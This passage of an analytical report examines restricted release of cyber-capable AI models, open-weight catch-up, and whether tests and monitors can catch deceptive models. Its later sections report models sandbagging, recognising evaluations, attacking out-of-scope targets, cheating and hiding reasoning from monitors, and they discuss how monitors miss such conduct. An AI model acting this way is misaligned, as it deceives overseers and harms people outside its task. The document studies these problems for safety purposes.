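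The table covers two hypothetical cases, in which an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview appeared at the start or the end of the estimated window. It uses the published counts closest to those dates. The last two rows also assume that 80% of users have installed each patch, which is an invented figure.

| | Around the end of August | November, lower count | November, higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
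| Flaws confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 | 6,009 |
| Flaws patched | 202 | 217 | 629 |
| Share patched | 4.4% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Share protected, if 80% of users install | 3.5% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| Share still exposed | 96.5% | 97.1% | 91.6% |

The number of confirmed flaws comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the August patch count, which Garrity read from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in early September.

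The two November counts conflict. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported at the end of the month that Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches. A burst of repairs in between could explain the difference, but the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in the previous two months. The ledger may instead be incomplete, since Anthropic warned in May that it was probably missing patches that maintainers had released without a public notice.

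Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, judges the results much more harshly. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is too severe, because outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966. But even by the most favourable figures in the table, about nine in ten confirmed flaws remain exposed.

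Attackers may not use every flaw that is exposed. Garrity tracked 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The head start could also explain the low number, since attackers did not yet have an equivalent model.

### Who can use the time

Results were much better where an organisation could repair its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

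The partners' combined results are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches for these and Anthropic's own findings together, equal to about 7% of the partners' total. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share of flaws repaired may be higher. The data come from only 33 organisations, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true number of flaws found to be at least five times as large. That projection does not cover how many have been fixed.

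Some of these gains did not require a restricted model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for companies, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Crediting a repair to the restriction would require showing that a public model could not have found the flaw, or that attackers would have found it sooner if Mythos had been available to everyone.

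### What shortens the window

Rival developers can end a head start by releasing a similar model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI found a comparable jump in its abilities. Its release reduced the head start less than an open release would have, because OpenAI could still monitor users and refuse requests. HaystackID reports that Anthropic forecast in June that other companies would release models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months, possibly without comparable safeguards.

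An open release is harder to contain. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use.

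Withholding the new model's weights could have only a limited effect, because Z.ai had already published the model it was built on. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain over GLM-5.2 came from further training on the same base model. Another group with enough skill and computing power could have attempted similar training without waiting for the new weights.

Open models are also cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

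Someone who steals a model's weights has the model immediately. If the thief publishes the weights, the time gained by restricting the release ends for everyone. If the thief is a government that keeps the weights secret, that time ends only for the government's targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, which should make theft harder.

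Distillation is slower than theft. A small group of vetted users gives distillers fewer accounts to exploit, so a restricted model may keep its lead longer than the general figures suggest. Anthropic gave up part of this advantage in June when it released Fable 5, which let outsiders collect answers from the same underlying model on any topic Fable 5's filters did not block.

A head start can also end for one task before it ends for others. Turning a published patch into an attack, for example, does not require a model as good as Mythos Preview. Attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was, which used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn many recent patches into working attacks, and that Anthropic's public models could do some of this with their safeguards off. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done the same with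 Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, for roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

Users who update slowly are therefore at greater risk than before. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, largely to protect these users, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The delay protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

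Different models also increasingly find the same flaws. Partly for this reason, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Google's Project Zero security team will reach the same limit a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that under such deadlines maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". The worked example supports his worry, because the volunteers who must work faster are already the slowest part of the process.

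### DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, published rules for when it might not release weights. A year earlier it had released its V3.2 model with documentation that did not mention safety testing, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted.

DeepSeek will now assess each model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes three levels.

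| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee; possibly a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models in at least one area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

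If DeepSeek cannot show that margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, release another version instead or limit some of the model's abilities. It will decide separately whether to offer the model through its website or API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek plans to test models with the online service's protections switched off, since those protections do not come with downloaded weights. DeepSeek has not yet closed any specific model.

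This policy probably does not change the estimate of four to seven months. DeepSeek's strictest rule applies to a model that has caught up with the closed frontier, but the head start ends when an open model matches the frontier of several months earlier. Suppose DeepSeek had a model as good as Mythos Preview in December 2026. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber. If both were stronger, DeepSeek's model would be at L2, and the company could publish it once its own committee approved. The review might add weeks. Unlike DeepSeek's threshold, a fixed one, such as the ability to write working exploits for well-protected software, would not rise as closed models improved.

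The choice of test could also change a model's level. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example, although DeepSeek's rules do not apply to it. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If those two were the closed models used for comparison, that score would put GLM-5.3 at L3. It scored below both on a benchmark for writing exploits, which would put it at L2. Epoch's cyber index would also put it at L2.

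DeepSeek's policy also doesn't bind other companies, including Z.ai, which made the open model that led Epoch's cyber index in October. There are signs of wider caution in China. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks. But it also cites a count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, who had published safety-test results for only 3.6% of them. The lag could grow if several of these companies adopted rules like DeepSeek's and applied them strictly. One company's policy, a few days old and judged by its own committee, is too little evidence to predict that.

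### The costs for people left out

A restriction also keeps a useful tool from defenders, as Commey objected. To measure how much ability its filters remove, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attack operations five times each. Help Net Security reports that the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the ordinary customer's level of access, while the model completed four with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. Anthropic meant to block attacks, but a small firm needs the blocked functions to test its own defences.

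Defenders left out of a restricted release can use open-weight models instead. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware crew, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. They may both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can run a large model during an emergency and few hospitals do.

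Firms with access may also gain a commercial advantage over those without it. HaystackID suggests that insurers could charge companies outside Project Glasswing more for cyber insurance, and that boards should ask whether their security suppliers are members. A good small supplier might then lose business because Anthropic had not picked it.

The US government can also interrupt foreign governments' and companies' access, as it did with the export-control order in June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that such interruptions encourage European countries to build their own models and developing countries to rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If RUSI is right, excluding allies could shorten later head starts by sending customers and talent to the developers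 of open models.

Restricted release also weakens outside scrutiny. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received or how freely they may test a model. Independent evaluators have a similar problem because there is no shared definition of "adequate" access. When a model is public, thousands of people the developer did not choose test it, and some of them will look for faults the developer would rather not publicise.

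RUSI also worries that attention to the most advanced models draws effort away from basic security, such as stronger logins and resistance to phishing. These measures protect an organisation whether or not it has access to Mythos, and however soon a rival catches up.

### What withholding costs the developer

Restricting Mythos Preview lost Anthropic fewer sales than a permanent ban would have. Anthropic kept the model from the general public for nine weeks before releasing Fable 5. It continued to sell its other models in the meantime, so it lost the extra revenue Mythos would have brought in over those weeks, plus whatever it still loses on the functions it blocks in Fable.

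*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in August at more than $65 billion. If a general release of Mythos Preview had raised revenue by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, Anthropic would have earned roughly $560 million more over nine weeks. Revenue was probably lower in April, so the real loss under the same assumption would be smaller. The estimate is still several times the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered its partners.

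Withholding a function costs a developer more as competitors catch up. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. When a competitor offers the function, a customer who was refused it can go there instead. The developer loses the sale, and the restriction no longer keeps the function from that customer.

### Is safety a competitive barrier?

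Some critics doubt that danger is the real reason for restricting these models. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* points out that a government which delays a release advertises the product, since customers will want a technology supposedly too powerful to sell. The essay also warns that a government could use the delay to press the developer to change how the model describes the world. Garrity wondered from the beginning whether Project Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign, because Anthropic published so little evidence.

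RUSI makes a related argument about market power. A company that the government treats as a trusted partner gains an advantage in winning public contracts, and smaller rivals may struggle to match it. Warnings about open-weight models can also benefit these companies, because those models compete with their paid services.

But a financial motive does not make the warning false. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* accepts that Anthropic profits when people avoid open models and still agrees with its warning. Independent evidence supports the basic claim about ability. AISI, which does not sell models, measured the jump in Mythos Preview's ability, and Mozilla shipped hundreds of fixes.

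The behaviour of Z.ai and DeepSeek is also hard to explain as a defence of closed models. Both companies attract users by publishing weights, yet Z.ai delayed a release over cyber risk and DeepSeek wrote a policy that could prevent a release. Z.ai may have welcomed the publicity, and the two-week delay did it little harm. But if the danger were just a story that helped American companies, their open-weight competitors would have good reason to dispute it.

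Even when a model is dangerous enough to justify restricting it, the choice of who gets access can be arbitrary. RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and how someone who is denied access can appeal. Anthropic now publishes criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply, but it decides the second application itself. RUSI argues that a shared standard would help developers too, since each company now negotiates alone with a government that can put pressure on it.

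### When a restriction does more good than harm

A restriction is most useful when the withheld model can do something dangerous that people cannot already do with a model that lacks safeguards. If GLM-5.3 can turn a published patch into an attack, blocking the same task in Fable mainly inconveniences defenders. Blocking a harder task that no open model can do still keeps that capability from most attackers.

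Defenders must also be able to get access, find and check each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it before open models catch up. Mozilla, with its own engineers and early access, could do much of this within a month or two. A volunteer project whose code is built into many other products could take longer. If its maintainers receive a checked report after three months, write a patch in the two weeks that Anthropic measured, and then wait three months for the other products to adopt it, the process takes six and a half months. That is slightly shorter than a seven-month lag but two and a half months longer than a four-month one.

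The slowest projects therefore need help earliest, and they need other kinds of help more than access to the model. Anthropic has already found more flaws than maintainers can handle. Money for maintainers, tested patches sent with the reports, and faster updates would probably protect more people than finding another few thousand flaws.

A restricted release should also benefit those without access. A small clinic does not need Mythos if its software suppliers use it and send the clinic the fixes, but it loses out if the suppliers have no access or if filters in the public version stop its own staff from investigating an attack. A restriction is easier to justify when the developer keeps ordinary defensive work open to everyone, accepts qualified foreign and small organisations on the same terms as large American ones, and lets an outside body review refusals.

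Finally, the developer should loosen the restriction as its benefit shrinks. It could retest the best open model every few months and unblock any function that the open model performs as well as the closed one. An attacker might still prefer the closed model because it is more reliable or because they wouldn't need their own hardware to run it, so the developer would have reason to keep monitoring how people use these functions after unblocking them.

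## Can tests and monitoring catch a model that deceives?

A developer that loosens a restriction because attackers already have an equivalent tool has addressed only misuse. The model itself may also misbehave, and wider access gives it more opportunities. Before widening access, the developer has to use the model's behaviour in tests and with a small group of early users to predict its behaviour in perhaps a billion sessions a day. That prediction fails if the model acts differently when it recognises a test, or conceals what it has done.

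In 2026, tests and monitors caught a lot of misbehaviour that models made little effort to hide. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-6 Astra suggest that these tests and monitors would catch much less from a model that tried to hide its misbehaviour.

### Deception, sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model deceives people when it leads them to a false belief strategically rather than by mistake. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looks for cases where a model misrepresents, omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important. The output alone often doesn't show whether the model was deceptive or mistaken. If a coding agent reports that a program passed its tests when it didn't, the agent may have misread the results or covered up a failure.

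Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. A model that failed a hacking test on purpose could therefore reach the public with weaker safeguards than it needed.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It isn't dishonest in itself, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety documentation for the model, compares tests in which a model reasons about its grading to tests that the model already saw in training. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, because a model may be careless when it mistakes a real system for a toy one.

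More capable models make all of this worse. *Loss of oversight*, a post about AISI's study *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, identifies growing capability as the dominant problem. Models get better at subverting checks, at understanding their own situation, and at work that people struggle to follow. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

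Testers also have less idea what score to expect from a stronger model. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the model had failed on purpose, the result would have matched AISI's forecast, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to investigate.

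Open refusals also lower a score, but testers can correct for them. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. It could not have made this correction if Astra had deliberately given wrong answers instead of refusing.

### Evaluation awareness is rising

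Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. This increase suggests that training itself can make a model more likely to recognise tests.

A year later, Apollo found higher rates in Astra during a three-day study before the model's release. In 41.1% of samples, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

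In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had so little time.

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and removed the final turn of each conversation. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final turn, while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

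The replays were fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real record from each pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. This comparison is rough because several models had produced the originals. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is the best evidence that Astra's better behaviour was more than a reaction to tests. However, the filter removes only awareness that a model writes down, and how much goes unwritten is unknown.

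### Two tests that ranked the same models differently

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack systems outside its assignment. The test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted a second target nearby that they had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

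AISI tested a similar tendency and got the opposite ranking of the models. It simulated a difficult security exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The targets were all simulated and outside the scope of the exercise.

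Clearer instructions made attacks much rarer. OpenAI's system card, published earlier the same month, reports lower figures from AISI's testing. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also asked for permission 81% of the time, which the two older models never did. But it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, including when its reasoning had identified the reply as automated.

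Neither test gives a rate for ordinary use. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and it sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, 29.2% greatly overstates the danger. OpenAI's zero may understate the danger, because a model that suspects it is being tested may avoid misbehavior it would otherwise engage in. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts the result partly because of evaluation awareness. OpenAI itself found that Astra often reasoned about whether the tasks in that test were intentionally impossible.

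Real incidents make AISI's result harder to dismiss. During one of AISI's security exercises, agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. AISI also notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated can still harm real people if it is mistaken.

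Smaller breaches of the rules are common. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tested in AISI's cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to achieve the goal as cheating.

### When the reasoning shows less

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a new and "fragile" opportunity for safety. A person or a second model can read the reasoning and notice a bad intention before the model acts on it, but the reasoning is not guaranteed to be complete.

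OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitorability fell with Astra. The company compared monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra's reasoning was less useful to the monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and left out relevant evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but the monitor that saw both reasoning and actions still generally did worse with Astra.

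OpenAI and AISI also measured abilities that could help a model avoid a monitor.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
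| Sandbagging that a reasoning-only monitor caught, after OpenAI told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

A time horizon is the length of problem that a model solves with a 50% success rate. AISI warns that the estimate for Astra may be too high, since the model may have seen some of the problems in training. The trend is still worrying because a monitor cannot read a model's reasoning if the model doesn't need to write it down.

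The last row comes from a test of dangerous knowledge in which OpenAI told both models to underperform. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. A monitor that looked specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but little of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model, even with the whole record to examine. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

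That finding concerns what Astra can do when told to, not what it does unprompted. In the sandbagging test, telling Astra about the monitor without asking it to hide anything made little difference. It made more difference in another experiment, where OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra wasn't told about it. It caught substantially fewer when OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, even though OpenAI didn't ask Astra to avoid detection.

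### What monitors still catch

Monitors did much better when they could see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In the experiment with the planted target, a monitor with the full record caught every attack. OpenAI also asked Astra to secretly carry out sabotage while doing ordinary programming in a copy of the company's systems, and a sensitive monitor with the full record caught almost all of it. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly break out of a sandbox, the monitor with the full record caught every escape.

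The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable than the sensitive monitor. It ranks alerts by urgency and pages security staff only for the most urgent, and it sometimes ranked Astra's sabotage lower. OpenAI had built the sensitive monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. A company can't run such a monitor on all its traffic unless someone has time to deal with the alarms.

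Astra also failed to conceal long chains of reasoning. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its work, and asked it to solve them secretly during a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but the full-record monitor always detected the hidden work. This suggests that a plan that requires a lot of written reasoning would leave traces. This protection will weaken if models can do more without writing anything down.

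Other searches for deception have found little. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. AISI also found none when it tested Astra without prompting it towards sabotage. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by December 2025 AISI had never detected intentional sandbagging in its test runs, although some models could sandbag when told to. AISI warned in the same report that its detection methods might become less effective as models improved. These results are evidence against frontier models routinely deceiving their testers, but weaker evidence against deception that is rare or that the tests would miss.

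Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could make developers less dependent on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic already uses a probe of Claude Opus 5's internal activity to detect dangerous requests. Detecting deception is harder because developers need reliable examples of it to build the probe. They can tell a model to lie and record its internal activity, but lying on request may look different internally from other lying. OpenAI is investigating monitoring of internal activity as one alternative, and says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

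### What a month without failures proves

Real use avoids some of the problems with tests because the tasks are genuine. Suppose fifty organisations each run 1,000 sessions a day for 30 days, and monitors find no serious failure in those 1.5 million sessions. If each session independently has probability *p* of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If *p* is that rate and *n* is the number of sessions, then (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. With 1.5 million sessions, the bound is 2 failures per million.

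A public model might run a billion sessions a day, and at that scale the bound still allows for up to 2,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the fifty organisations would need to run 3 billion sessions without a failure, which would take them about 164 years.

Small tests can rule out only much higher rates of deception. Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs in which it had explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The upper bound on the rate of false labels from those runs is 150 per million, and it applies only to that task.

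The calculation also assumes that monitors catch every failure. If they catch only a fraction *d*, the chance that a session produces a detected failure falls to *dp*, and the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). If monitors catch a tenth of failures, the bound is 20 per million, or up to 20,000 failures a day at a billion daily sessions. In an OpenAI sandbagging test on programming tasks, the first layer of the company's production monitoring caught 2.1% of cases when Astra had instructions to avoid detection. At that rate, the bound would be about 95 per million. If monitors catch no failures, a clean record provides no bound.

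A developer can reduce the exposure by widening access in steps. The table adds a middle stage with 5 million sessions a day and assumes 30 days without a failure at each stage.

| Stage | Sessions a day | Failures a day that earlier stages cannot rule out | Bound at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty organisations | 50,000 | No earlier evidence | 2 per million |
| Larger group | 5 million | 10 | 0.02 per million |
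| General release | 1 billion | 20 | 0.0001 per million |

The middle stage cuts the possible failures on the first day of general release from 2,000 to 20, because a month with the larger group produces a hundred times as much evidence. If monitors catch only a tenth of failures, every figure in the last two columns is ten times higher, but the extra stage still cuts possible first-day failures by a factor of 100.

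Monitoring may get worse as access widens. Suppose a sensitive monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of sessions. The fifty organisations would generate 500 false alarms a day, which a team of reviewers could probably handle, but a general release would generate 10 million. The developer would have to make the monitor less sensitive or leave most alarms unread, and would then miss failures it could have caught in the first month.

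### When the first users' sessions are a poor guide

The bound applies to a wider release only if later sessions resemble the earlier ones. A model that behaves differently when it recognises monitoring breaks this assumption. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises monitoring, but misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions when it doesn't. If it recognised monitoring in every session of the limited release, it would not misbehave at all that month. If the wider release then had a billion sessions a day and the model failed to recognise monitoring in half of them, it would misbehave 50,000 times a day.

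Such a model has to recognise monitoring very consistently to avoid detection. If it missed the signs in 10% of the 1.5 million sessions, it would misbehave about 15 times during the month. At 1%, it would misbehave 1.5 times on average, and would have about a one in five chance of not misbehaving at all. A large limited release is therefore good at exposing a model that recognises monitoring only some of the time, provided the monitors notice the misbehaviour. It offers little protection against a model that treats every session as monitored because the release is limited.

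Developers can narrow the difference between a monitored trial and public service by keeping the same monitoring after they widen access. A model then has less reason to treat the two differently. OpenAI partly did this when it extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. The approach leaves gaps where customers are exempt from logging, and it cannot help with failures the monitors miss.

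Even if the model is honest, a limited release can miss failures because its users are unrepresentative. Suppose a model fails in a tenth of sessions that involve an unusual situation, such as a confused user giving it control of a bank account. If that situation arises once in a million sessions at security companies, the limited release will include only one or two such sessions, and there is an 86% chance that the model fails in none of them. If it arises once in a thousand sessions among the public, a billion sessions a day will produce 100,000 failures a day. Security professionals are useful early users for finding technical faults, but they don't represent the wider public.

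The sessions may not be independent either. A company that runs the same automated job 1,000 times a day learns much less than one that runs 1,000 different jobs. At the extreme, if all of an organisation's sessions succeed or fail together, the release amounts to 50 observations, and the bound is about 6%. Failures can also cluster, as they did when many OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. An average failure rate does not measure the damage that such failures can do together.

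Attackers also search for the sessions that go wrong, so a weakness that appears once in a billion ordinary sessions may appear every time for someone who has found the trigger. Finally, the bound applies only to the version that people used. By December 2026 AISI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the new version's median run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can learn little from the older model about what the newer one will do with that extra speed.

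### What a limited release can establish

A limited release can show that a model often fails and uncover kinds of failure that testers did not think to look for. Bad results are easier to act on than good ones. For example, OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model went beyond its authorised scope in internal tests. A good result supports the narrower claim that detectable failures are rare in that version of the model, with those users, tasks and monitoring.

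The detection rate matters most to that claim, and developers can measure it. They can have a model misbehave on purpose in a safe copy of the working system, mix those records with ordinary ones and count how many of the planted records the monitors flag. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, could choose the planted cases so that the developer cannot tune the monitors to them. The result would replace the guess of one tenth in the calculation, but it would only cover failures that people know how to imitate and would probably be too optimistic for new kinds of deception.

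Developers could also widen the variety of users before increasing their number. Five hundred schools, clinics, shops and households would reveal more about public use than another five hundred security firms, even if they ran fewer sessions. Developers could then expand the model's permissions as a separate step, letting it draft payments at first and make them only later.

None of this can show that a model is honest. A model that deceives only when the stakes are high, or when it has more access than any early user gave it, could produce the same clean record as an honest one. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, such as in control of a power grid, even a bound of 2 per million is far too weak. The developer then needs limits that hold however the model behaves, such as withholding the permission or requiring a person to approve each action.

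## What changes when every user has a personal assistant?

A personal assistant is an AI system that remembers its user, has access to the user's accounts and acts on the user's behalf. A chatbot can suggest a reply to a landlord, while an assistant can find the landlord's email, send the reply and pay the rent. An electricity company can pay someone to approve each action its AI system takes, but a person who lets an assistant handle their email has to approve its actions alone, often on a phone and in a hurry. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) defines these assistants as systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. Much of the trouble so far has come from assistants doing things their users did not expect.

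### How far assistants have spread

Meta launched its assistant, Muse, on 8 September 2026. By the company's October earnings call, Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, about a quarter of whom used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) reports that the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, which is consistent with Meta's figures.

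Other companies' assistants reached fewer people or did less. OpenAI's "dots" required a $100-a-month subscription (Hindustan Times, *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*). Apple's new Siri and Google's Gemini Spark lacked many of Muse's abilities (The Daily Upside, *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*). Elon Musk's Grok Bot had been in public testing since August.

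Chatbots have far more users than Muse. OpenAI announced over a billion active users in July, but The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that this total combines users of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects to outside applications. Most of those people have never given OpenAI's software control of an account. Google's Gemini app and Meta's older chatbot each have about a billion users a month, while Muse had about 1% as many.

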